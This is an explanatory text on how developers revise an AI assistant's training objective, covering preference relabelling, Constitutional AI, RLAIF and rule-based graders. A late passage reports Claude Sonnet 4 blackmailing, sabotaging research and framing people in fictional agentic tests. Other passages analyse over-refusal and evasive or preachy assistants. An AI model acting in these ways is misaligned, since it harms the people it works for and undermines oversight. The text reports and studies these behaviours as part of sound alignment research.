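Tags help only if they match the new rule. A topic tag such as "self-harm" would help reviewers find the hotline answers, but nobody would have tagged answers as evasive before the developer saw evasiveness as a problem. Movva and colleagues developed a method that can find such features afterwards. They applied it to votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and found that users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling only the harmful examples improved safety by 37%, with no loss of general performance.

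This is good evidence that a developer can repair part of a dataset and keep the rest. But toxic content is fairly easy to recognise. A revision that favoured a slightly warmer tone could affect almost every pair, and the labels it made wrong would be much harder to isolate.

A reward model can also help find labels to review. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check several preference datasets and found a non-negligible number of pairs in which it scored the rejected answer higher. These disagreements were less common for code, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot. A disagreement may also be the reward model's mistake, so someone still has to review the pair to decide which answer is better.

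After a revision, the developer would need to run this check with a reward model that reflects the new objective, because one trained on the old labels would mostly reproduce them. A small batch of new labels might be enough to train a rough reward model that flags pairs whose old labels look wrong, for people to read.

The search doesn't have to find every label that needs reversing. Suppose reviewers find 360 out of 400 and miss 40. If all 400 concern the same choice and the missed labels are scattered at random, the corrected labels outnumber the missed ones nine to one, which gives a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the new rule. But if the 40 are all in Portuguese, because the search worked poorly in that language, the assistant may keep following the old rule with Portuguese speakers.

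### Reusing separate labels

A developer can make later revisions cheaper by recording a separate judgement for each quality it cares about. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when their criteria conflicted, such as when someone made a potentially harmful request. If OpenAI had later wanted to put harmlessness first, an overall ranking would not have shown which choices depended on putting helpfulness first.

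Suppose that labellers had instead rated the two answers about painkillers from 0 to 4 for usefulness and for caution. The direct answer gets 4 for usefulness and 2 for caution, and the answer that sends the user to a pharmacist gets 1 and 4. If the old objective gives usefulness a weight of 0.3 and caution 0.7, the direct answer scores 2.6 and the pharmacist answer 3.1. Swapping the weights changes the scores to 3.4 and 1.9, so the developer can reverse the preference without having anyone read the answers again. The order changes when the weight on usefulness passes 0.4, and the developer can also calculate which other pairs the new weights would reverse.

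Anthropic benefited from keeping its helpfulness and harmlessness labels separate. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, which shows how often the two qualities conflicted. When their assistant proved too cautious, they partly corrected it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which required no new human labels. Because the two sets were separate, the company could also replace only the harmlessness labels for *Constitutional AI*.

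Rating each quality separately takes labellers longer, and the developer still has to decide how to combine the ratings. *When Data is the Algorithm* examined HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. It found that ranking answers by a simple average of their ratings often gave a different order from a specialised reward model's. That doesn't prove the average wrong, but a developer should check new weights against some fresh human comparisons before training on the result.

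Reweighting also fails when a revision changes what a quality means. An evasive refusal often counted as a good result under Anthropic's old harmlessness labels. Nobody had rated how well the assistant explained itself, so no choice of weights could supply that judgement. OpenAI's new policy likewise counts useful alternatives and well-reasoned refusals as forms of help. If a developer's helpfulness ratings covered only whether the assistant had done what the user asked, the developer would have to collect new ratings for these answers.

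### When no stored answer will do

Bai, Jones and colleagues had to collect new data when they wanted their assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the user to drop it. Their crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful answer at each turn, and the conversation had continued from there. The assistant could learn from this data what to avoid, but not what to do instead, because beyond the first turn there were no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

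They planned to collect new conversations in which people chose the best available answer. Even this needed careful instructions, because in early trials some crowdworkers were confused by having to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful answer, and often made mistakes.

Bad examples are easier to add to a dataset than good ones. OpenAI could repair its data for roughly 2,700 harmless prompts by drawing bad examples from one short list of bare refusals, which fit almost any request. Good examples have to be specific to each prompt. A good refusal with an explanation has to address the particular request, and a safe overview of car theft requires some knowledge of car theft.

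Taking more samples from the current model may not produce answers that meet the new objective if its training has taught it to avoid them. In OpenAI's data collection, Mu and colleagues let labellers give the model special instructions to produce the kind of answer they needed, or write the ideal answer themselves. Writing an answer takes longer than choosing one, so a developer should find out how many prompts need written answers before booking a vendor. Reviewers can identify these prompts while relabelling the affected pairs, by marking every pair in which neither answer meets the new objective.

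## Generating new labels from written principles

A language model can write the missing answers in place of people by revising bad answers to fit a written principle. It can also judge which of two answers fits the principle better. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model does both, guided by a short list of principles called a constitution.

### Rewriting harmful answers

The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it often complies with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, then told it to criticise and rewrite its own answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. When asked what is wrong with that answer, the assistant writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to remove the harmful content, it advises against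 the idea and mentions the legal risk.

Each principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one for criticising an answer and one for rewriting it. The researchers wrote 16 of these pairs and drew one at random for each round. Some pairs cover harm in general, while others concern gender bias, crime, or whether an answer suits young children. Four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts produced about 731,000 rewritten answers.

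The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed less. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the model's fourth criticism was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nobody in the conversation had mentioned a child. The principle drawn at random for that criticism was apparently the one about children. For large models, asking directly for a rewritten answer worked almost as well as asking for a criticism first. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms anyway because they might make the model's reasoning easier to see.

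The researchers then trained a language model with no prior assistant training to imitate the rewritten answers. To keep it useful, they also trained it on two of the helpful assistant's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the helpful-only one, but more harmful than one trained with reinforcement learning on human harmlessness labels.

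This supervised stage matters when the training objective changes because reinforcement learning makes little progress if the model almost never writes a high-scoring answer. A developer who wants the model to explain its refusals can add that to the rewriting instructions and get an example for every stored prompt, instead of collecting examples from people.

### A multiple-choice question

The next stage produces preference labels. The supervised model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and the researchers show both to a labelling model, along with the conversation and one principle from a separate set of 16. The labelling model must choose option A or B. One principle asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few worked examples before the question show the format.

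The researchers read the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next word, instead of having it write out its choice, and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives A 0.42 and B 0.18, with the rest spread over other words, the label becomes 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. This is a soft label because it records how strongly the model favours A, whereas a hard label would record only that the model favours A.

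With a soft label *q* for answer A, the penalty in reward-model training becomes

$$L(d) = -q\,\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\,\ln\left(1-\sigma(d)\right)$$

where *d* is A's score minus B's. The penalty is lowest at *d* = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is about 0.85 when *q* is 0.7. A hard label sets *q* to 1, and then no finite gap is large enough: the penalty keeps falling as the scores move apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspected that this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices the model made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

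The researchers also had the labelling model reason in writing before it chose, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. For this they used the helpful assistant as the labelling model, because it wrote better reasoning. But once a model has written an argument for one response, it gives that response a probability close to 1, even when the two responses are close in quality. Assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers, so the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it.

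| Highest probability a label can have | Score gap that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |

Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results. The narrower range discards a lot of information, because nearly every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6 and an obvious case counts no more than a doubtful one.

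The labelling model produced one comparison for each of the 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the model supplied about 57% of the labels. They trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it, as they would have with human labels alone.

Before relying on a model's judgement, the researchers tested it on 438 comparisons of their own, about half of them written to be difficult. Some of the difficult ones paired an evasive answer with a better one that was also harmless. The larger models judged considerably better when they wrote out their reasoning. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the researchers expected bigger models to match them.

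### The work people still did

Constitutional AI removed people only from labelling harmlessness. People still supplied every helpfulness label, and those labels also trained the assistant that the method starts from. Of the initial prompts, people wrote all the ordinary ones and 42,496 of the harmful ones, and a model wrote the other 140,335 harmful ones from examples. A model then wrote nearly a million more prompts for reinforcement learning, so people wrote about 14% of the final pool. The researchers also wrote the principles and the worked examples.

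Testing AI feedback still took a lot of human labour. Crowdworkers made 18,409 comparisons, 10,274 for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. That is almost as many as the 20,000 usable comparisons needed in the earlier illustrative labelling round, at $10 a pair, which AI feedback might have replaced. However, the tests covered 24 versions of the assistants, with about 770 comparisons per version. At that rate, a developer checking two versions would need roughly 1,500.

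The crowdworkers rated the assistants trained with AI feedback as significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, without a great loss of helpfulness. The researchers found that the assistants trained with AI feedback were almost never evasive. Anthropic's older human labels had rewarded evasive answers, so the project reached a new objective without buying new harmlessness labels. But Bai and colleagues had no comparison assistant trained on human labels made under the new instructions.

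### Harsh answers and a change of wording

When Bai and colleagues trained their assistants for too long, some became overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts. Others added stock comforting phrases, such as "valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. One assistant was asked whether white people are superior to other races. It firmly rejected the idea, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen. If a kind phrase raises the reward model's score a little on almost any prompt, the assistant will learn through reinforcement learning to add it to almost every answer.

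The principles may have contributed. Several of those used for labelling favour answers that are friendly, polite or thoughtful, and one of the rewriting principles gives a caring friend or therapist as the example to follow. None of these is unreasonable, but a labelling model that applies them tens of thousands of times can turn a mild preference for warmth into a consistent one.

The researchers responded in part by rewriting principles so that the labelling model would avoid choosing overreactive or accusatory answers. Three of the 16 published labelling principles include such a warning. Under one of them, the model is supposed to choose the less harmful response but avoid any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". With principles drawn at random, the model would have used those three for about 34,000 of the labels.

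Anthropic made this small revision by changing some sentences in the principles and running the labelling again. With human labellers, it would have needed another round of instructions and comparisons. The evidence that the revision worked is weak, though. The researchers judged the improvement by reading answers and reported no measurements. They also credited soft labels, clamping and the use of many principles at once, so nobody can tell how much the new wording contributed.

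Drawing principles at random also dilutes the effect of an edit. Suppose 12 of the 16 principles lead the labelling model to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one with probability 0.8, while the other four lead it to do so with probability 0.3. Across many similar pairs, the average label is 0.675 and the best-fitting score gap is 0.73. Revising one of the four weak principles so that it also produces 0.8 raises the gap only to 0.88, while revising all four raises it to 1.39. The reward model learns a blend, as it does when a dataset mixes old and new human labels, but here the developer can read all 16 principles in a few minutes.

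### Human and model labels on the same pairs

Because Anthropic changed several things at once, its results couldn't show whether a model's labels were as good as people's. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this more directly at Google. They took datasets of prompts and answer pairs that people had already labelled, and had a large PaLM 2 model judge every pair again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model.

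The order of the answers tended to sway the labelling model, so the researchers asked it about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If an answer scored 0.8 when shown first and 0.4 when shown second, its label was 0.6. Having the model explain its reasoning before choosing consistently brought its labels closer to people's. Longer instructions, similar to those a human labeller would get, helped on some tasks but not others.

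Human evaluators then compared the trained models with a baseline that had only supervised training. For the third task, they instead judged each answer as harmless or harmful.

| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

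The baseline's harmless rate was 64%. On the first two tasks, the differences between AI and human feedback weren't statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two kinds of model directly, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. Lee and colleagues also tried a labelling model no larger than the model being trained, and evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

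The 12-point lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret because the human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 data, which crowdworkers had labelled largely according to their own ideas of harm. A model working from one set of instructions may have beaten those labels without being better than well-instructed people. The measure also doesn't account for usefulness, so an assistant that politely refused every request could score 100%.

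Lee and colleagues' experiment is most useful as a guide to relabelling after a revision because it put new labels on old pairs. But they were trying to reproduce the preferences already in the data. They chose their instructions to the labelling model by measuring how often its labels matched people's, on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. After a revision, a developer couldn't do this with its stored labels, because a labelling model that matched them perfectly would be following the old objective. The developer would need a gold set, a small number of careful human labels made under the new instructions.

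Neither Google's experiment nor Anthropic's measured a full change of objective. Measuring one would require changing the written instructions, having people and a model each relabel the data, training an assistant on each set of labels, and checking both assistants against the new instructions. Lee and colleagues also tested having a model score answers directly during reinforcement learning, which leaves no reward model to retrain.

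### One hundred safety rules

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) relabelled Anthropic's human preference data using rules that the crowdworkers had never seen. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Applying all 100 to every pair would be slow, and many would be irrelevant. Drawing rules at random, as in Constitutional AI, can apply a rule about mental health to a question about data privacy.

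Their solution was a small model that picks five rules for each pair. Write ψ<sub>i</sub>(A) for answer A's score on rule *i*, between 0 and 1. They trained the small model to find the set *S* of five rules that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S}\left(\left|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)\right| + \gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x, u_i)\right)$$

The first term favours rules on which the two answers differ most, and the second, weighted by γ, favours rules *u*<sub>i</sub> whose meaning is close to the prompt *x*. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then scores both answers on the five chosen rules, and the answer with the higher average score becomes the preferred one.

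This can go wrong, for example, when a user has locked the keys inside their own car. Answer A explains how to open the door, and answer B declines and suggests a locksmith. A might score 0.3 and B 0.9 on a rule against helping thieves, and A 0.4 and B 0.8 on a rule about respecting property. Both score 1 on a rule against insults, so the method ignores that rule. If we use two rules instead of five, A averages 0.35 and B averages 0.85, and the label favours the refusal. Because the rules were about safety, A got little credit for solving the user's problem.

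Li and colleagues drew samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the same data with either the original human labels or the new ones. They tested the reward models on the safety section of RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over two random samples of each size.

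| Pairs and labels | Requests to refuse ("Do Not Answer" set) | Harmless requests to answer | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, model | 85.7 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| 1,000, human | 76.1 | 95.8 | 92.4 |
| 2,000, model | 86.8 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| 2,000, human | 75.6 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| 5,000, model | 90.1 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| 5,000, human | 72.8 | 94.0 | 91.2 |

Relabelling improved the overall score at every size, and Li and colleagues present this as a sign that their labels could be better than people's. However, the middle columns suggest a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With 5,000 pairs, the relabelled data led to about 24 more correct choices among the 136 questions an assistant should refuse, but about 11 more mistakes among the 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer worried about over-refusal might reasonably prefer the reward model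 trained on the human labels.

The new labels followed the rules, which prioritised safety. The experiment resembles a real revision more closely than Google's does, because its written standard differed from the one behind the old labels. It also shows that a few thousand relabelled pairs can quickly change a reward model. Its main weakness is that the starting model may have been strong already. Li and colleagues built their principal reward model on an existing one that scored 92.7 overall and 96.4 on harmless requests. If they used the same starting model here, most of the resulting model's ability came from earlier training, and relabelling raised the overall score by about one point but lowered the score on harmless requests by nearly seven.

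The relabelling test also covered only the reward model. Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on two small assistants, and both improved on a safety test, but they used a reward model trained on 1,000 synthetic pairs. Nobody trained an assistant on the relabelled human data to see whether it refused more harmless requests.

The system would need some extra work if its rules changed. The small model can choose only among the 100 rules it has learned about, so a developer who added a new one would have to score example pairs on it and train the small model again. Rewriting an existing rule might take less work, especially for a developer who had kept the separate scores for each rule and could rescore the answers on the rewritten rule and keep the other scores.

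### What a change of wording sets in motion

Editing a principle doesn't change an assistant already trained on the old one, so a developer using Constitutional AI has to repeat several steps.

| Part of the process | Work after a revision |
|---|---|
| Principles and worked examples | People edit the text and replace any examples that show the old rule |
| Rewritten answers and supervised training | The developer repeats this stage if its model rarely writes the kind of answer it now wants |
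| Preference labels | The labelling model judges stored or new pairs under the revised text |
| Reward model | The developer trains it again on the new labels and any old ones that still hold |
| Reinforcement learning | The developer runs it again with the new reward model |
| Testing | People compare the old and new assistants under the revised instructions |

A developer using human labels has to do nearly all of this too. With AI feedback, the developer doesn't have to contract a vendor, train labellers or wait for their labels, but reinforcement learning is no faster.

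Using a model to generate labels changes how a developer might look for outdated ones. In the earlier example, 400 labels out of 10,000 needed reversing, and paying people to read every pair cost $100,000. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per label, a model could judge all 10,000 for under $100. But replacing every label would throw away thousands of human judgements that the revision hadn't affected. The developer could instead run the labelling model twice, once with the old wording and once with the new, and review only the pairs where its choice changes. Some choices would change by chance, and swapping the order of the answers, as Lee and colleagues did, would help to screen those out.

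Human labels for other qualities can still limit the effect of a revision. In Bai and colleagues' mixture, about 43% of the comparisons were human judgements of helpfulness, which a new rule about harm would not change. If those labellers had preferred full instructions and the new rule favoured a cautious overview, the reward model would be trained on conflicting labels. The researchers expected that models could eventually supply the helpfulness labels too, but left that for later work.

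### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

In 2022 Anthropic used short lists of principles, but in January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude that replaced a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of how it wants the assistant to behave and why. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put the constitution's length at 20,000 words and discussed its use in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. An earlier version was in use by late 2025. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, confirmed that the model had been trained on it.

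According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are the most similar to the 2022 labels. Anthropic does not state in its announcement how many human labels it still buys.

The longer text is harder for a model to apply. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they concede that rules are more predictable and their violations easier to spot. They worry that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the user, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. They also expect to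 revise the document in important ways, so Anthropic will again face the cost of changing its training objective.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic turned parts of the constitution into training data. Anthropic was trying to fix a fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests where the model worked on its own with software tools, it sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. At the time, most of Anthropic's data for training good behaviour came from ordinary chats and included no tool use, so the stored data didn't cover the new situation, even though nobody had revised the objective to permit blackmail.

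For their most efficient dataset, the researchers split the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted and improved the user's message, then answered it under extra instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote its answer to fit that section. Training on this dataset reduced the bad behaviour as much as training on one 28 times larger, whose scenarios closely resembled the tests. Without the final rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 times higher.

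That last step developed from the 2022 rewriting, but it uses a section of explanation instead of a short instruction. Working section by section could also make later revisions easier. If Anthropic records which section each conversation came from, it can regenerate only the conversations for an edited section. Human preference labels can rarely be traced to a particular sentence in this way.

Other parts of the process may make a revision take longer. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, on model-written documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that models that started out better behaved stayed ahead through later reinforcement learning. An edit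 to the constitution might therefore make these documents outdated as well as the labels, and correcting the documents means returning to an earlier stage of training than Constitutional AI did in 2022.

Filtering new data with an old reward model can also make the data less useful. In an early attempt, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 conversations similar to the tests and used a model with written instructions to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on them cut the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's existing RLHF training worked even less well, and the researchers think this was because it was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations. A developer can quickly rewrite its principles and generate new answers, but if it uses the old reward model to select which answers to keep, it is still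 training partly on the old objective.

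## Graders that apply the current rules during training

A reward model trained on old labels carries the old objective into later training, whether the developer uses it to score answers or to filter data. The developer can avoid this by having a language model, called a grader, score each answer against the current written rules during reinforcement learning. The developer can rewrite the grader's instructions between training runs, and the grader will apply the new rules from the first answer of the next run.

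Mu and colleagues designed rule-based rewards for a company that periodically retrains a chatbot to match an updated behaviour specification. A conventional reward model still scores each answer for helpfulness. A grader then checks the answer against safety rules, and the results raise or lower the score.

### Yes-or-no questions about an answer

The OpenAI researchers noticed that language models were more accurate when asked one narrow question, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than when asked to rate an answer against a long policy. They therefore broke their policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, including "refuses", "uses judgemental language", "gives a disclaimer" and "contains disallowed content". For each proposition, the grader takes the conversation and a few examples as input and outputs yes or no. The researchers use the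 probabilities of the two words, so a doubtful case can count as 0.6 instead of a full yes.

A proposition that is true of a response can count for or against it, depending on the request. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, in which the assistant briefly apologizes and says it can't help. Someone who talks about suicide should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their distress and encourages them to seek help. Encouraging professional help is therefore required in a soft refusal but is a fault in a hard one. The assistant should answer harmless requests.

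Each prompt has to be assigned one of these three response types. OpenAI did this automatically, and human labels matched the assigned type for 85% of the prompts marked for an answer, 90% of those marked for a hard refusal and 96% of those marked for a soft one. A developer can keep the same assignments if it only changes the style of its assistant's refusals, but if it decides to answer questions the assistant used to refuse, it also has to reassign prompts.

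The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here *R*<sub>help</sub> is the helpfulness score, φ<sub>i</sub> is a feature such as the grader's probability that proposition *i* is true, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight on that feature. The researchers also included five combined features, such as the probability that an answer is ideal overall, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. Each type of response had between 18 and 23 features in total.

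### Two refusals and their weights

Suppose a user asks for malware and the assistant writes two refusals, one judgemental and one polite. Judgemental language has a weight of −1.2, and an apology has a weight of +0.3.

| | Judgemental refusal | Polite refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of judgemental language | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability of an apology | 0.1 | 0.95 |
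| Change from the rules | −1.05 | +0.225 |
| Total reward | 0.95 | 1.725 |

The helpfulness score alone favours the judgemental refusal by 0.5. With the rules added, the polite one leads by 0.775.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues minimise a hinge loss over pairs of answers whose correct order they know:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right)$$

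The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example it is 1 + 0.95 − 1.725, or 0.225, so fitting would strengthen the weights a little. Moving the weight on judgemental language to about −1.46 would bring the loss to zero. The pair would then stop influencing the fit, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty for a hard label keeps falling as the gap widens.

Nobody has to compare answers by hand to produce these pairs. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers had a model write four answers with chosen traits. If a prompt called for a hard refusal, they requested one ideal refusal, two with randomly chosen faults, and one answer containing the forbidden material. They used the grader and other filters to check that each answer had the intended traits, then ranked the answers by the written rules. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes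 on an ordinary laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

Now suppose the developer decides that refusals should no longer apologise. It changes the rule, reorders the example answers and refits the weights, which might change the apology weight from +0.3 to −0.3. A plain, polite refusal with a helpfulness score of 1.4 and a probability of 0.05 on each proposition would have scored 1.355 under the old weights, below the apologetic refusal's 1.725. Under the new weights it scores 1.325, above the apologetic refusal's 1.155. The grader's probabilities haven't changed, because whether an answer contains an apology doesn't depend on whether the developer wants one.

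Other revisions need a new proposition for the grader to check. For example, some human labellers favoured answers that referred users to a hotline, and a grader can't penalise those answers until one of its propositions covers them. OpenAI's list includes a proposition on whether an answer provides specific resources, which OpenAI prefers soft refusals to leave out. A developer adding such a proposition has to write it, choose examples for it and check that the grader judges it correctly.

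### The 518 answers that people labelled

The method used new human labels mainly to check the grader. The researchers generated 518 answers and labelled every relevant proposition for each one as true or false. Of these answers, 268 were to harmless requests, 132 to requests needing a hard refusal, and 118 to requests needing a soft one. The researchers ran the grader on this gold set, read its mistakes, rewrote its questions and repeated this, usually a few times.

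The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 93.6% accuracy across the propositions. Its accuracy was 99.6% for threatening language but only 82.9% for whether an answer fully complied with a request. The next largest grader averaged 74.8%. Assistants trained with larger graders also refused fewer harmless requests, so a developer can't save much by using a smaller grader without affecting the assistant.

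A gold set of this kind should also stay valid longer than a set of preference labels. A gold label might record that an answer contains a disclaimer, which remains true even if the developer stops wanting disclaimers. The exceptions are labels that refer to the policy itself. "Contains disallowed content" changes meaning when the developer allows more content, so people would have to check those labels again.

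### Results against human safety labels

The researchers compared an assistant trained with the rules against one trained on human safety labels and one trained only for helpfulness. Members of the team who knew the policy well judged the answers without seeing which assistant had written them. The test included 283 requests that the assistants should answer and 70 that they should refuse.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
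|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules and a grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is high only when both are high. The rules gave the best balance, with far less over-refusal than the human labels but slightly more unsafe output. F1 weights both kinds of mistake equally, so a developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the assistant trained on human labels.

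The F1 scores also understate the benefit of safety training, since the helpfulness-only assistant, which had none, scored 95.8. A larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations separates the three assistants more clearly. An OpenAI moderation model classified 73.7% of the helpfulness-only assistant's answers as safe, compared with 95.9% for the assistant trained with rules and 99.0% for the one trained on human labels.

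The researchers added the missing refusals to their human data before this comparison. Training with a grader doesn't require this addition, because the grader penalises the model for refusing harmless requests.

The researchers also got more from a small amount of human work by using rules. When they cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the size of the gold set, the resulting assistant did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and over-refusal. They call this comparison rough because different people had labelled the two sets.

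### Adding the rules to an outdated reward model

Mu and colleagues also tested their rules on a reward model trained with outdated safety data. Used alone, this reward model produced an assistant with a high rate of over-refusal. Adding the current rules made the assistant safer and cut over-refusals by 10%. The assistant had also begun with supervised training on old safety examples, so its outdated behaviour had two sources. Adding the same rules to the reward model trained on the researchers' newer human labels cut over-refusals by 16%.

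Of the experiments covered so far, this one most closely resembles a real revision in which the developer keeps its old reward model. It suggests that a developer can correct an outdated reward model without replacing the labels it was trained on. However, the paper gives little detail about how the old policy differed from the new one, and it doesn't compare the correction with relabelling the old data.

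The weights have to suit the reward model they correct. Suppose an old reward model scores a needless refusal at 2.4 and a useful answer at 1.0. For the useful answer to score 1 point higher than the refusal, the rules must shift the difference by 2.4 in its favour. If another reward model scores the refusal at 1.5 and the useful answer at 2.0, the shift needs to be only 0.5. A developer who changes the reward model should fit the weights again, even if the rules are the same.

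The rules also correct only what the propositions cover. If the old labels trained the reward model to give long answers lower scores, rules about refusals and judgemental language won't correct that. Removing the reward model altogether isn't an obvious solution. When the researchers scored safety prompts with the rules alone, over-refusals rose slightly, probably because the helpfulness score had been rewarding useful answers.

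Rewording a rule has little effect if training rarely produces a case where the rule applies. The assistant's soft refusals were poor at first, when there was about one prompt needing a soft refusal for every four needing an answer. Making the two numbers nearly equal improved the style of these refusals without harming the other safety results. A developer who changes a rule on a rare topic may therefore have to find more prompts on that topic.

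Rule-based rewards work best when a developer can describe good behaviour as a list of checks. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder for tasks such as writing a high-quality essay. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preference labels for qualities such as coherence. A developer could then revise the slang rule without affecting the human labels, though a new view of what makes an essay coherent would still affect them.

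### Scoring answers from 1 to 10

In one set of experiments at Google, Lee and colleagues used no trained reward model. Instead, a PaLM 2 model scored every summary or chat reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. For chat, they told the model that it was an expert rater and had it rate how helpful and honest each reply was, with 1 for a useless and dishonest reply and 10 for a perfect one.

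As in the labelling methods, the researchers used the probabilities of the possible replies and not just the most likely one. The score is their weighted average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the average is 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the score to lie between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36 if the scale is linear. Averaging helps because many answers of different quality would get the same whole number. Two replies that would both get a 7 might average 6.8 and 7.3, so the training algorithm can still encourage the better one.

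The researchers compared direct scoring on summaries with training a reward model on pairs labelled by an equally small PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators preferred the direct-scoring model's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 74% of the time, against 68% for the model trained with a reward model. When evaluators compared the two trained models with each other, they preferred the direct-scoring model's summaries 60% of the time.

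Longer summaries explain part of this lead. After a statistical correction for length, the figures were 65% and 59% against the baseline, and 56% in the direct comparison. On helpful dialogue, evaluators preferred the model trained with direct scores to the baseline 66% of the time, even though the scores came from the same model that training started from.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement on summaries. A reward model may lose some of the labelling model's judgement when it learns from the labels. It also becomes less accurate as the trained model's answers drift, a problem that affects a scorer less if it hasn't learned from a fixed set of pairs. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but both apply to a developer that has revised its objective.

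After a revision, the developer would only have to rewrite the scoring instructions before training again. The Google researchers didn't test this, because they used one set of instructions per task throughout. Their instructions were also much broader than OpenAI's propositions. When a model is told to rate "helpfulness", its scores depend on how it interprets the word, as human labellers' scores do when their instructions are vague. A developer that changed its policy on medical advice would have to describe the new policy in the instructions and check that this changed the scores.

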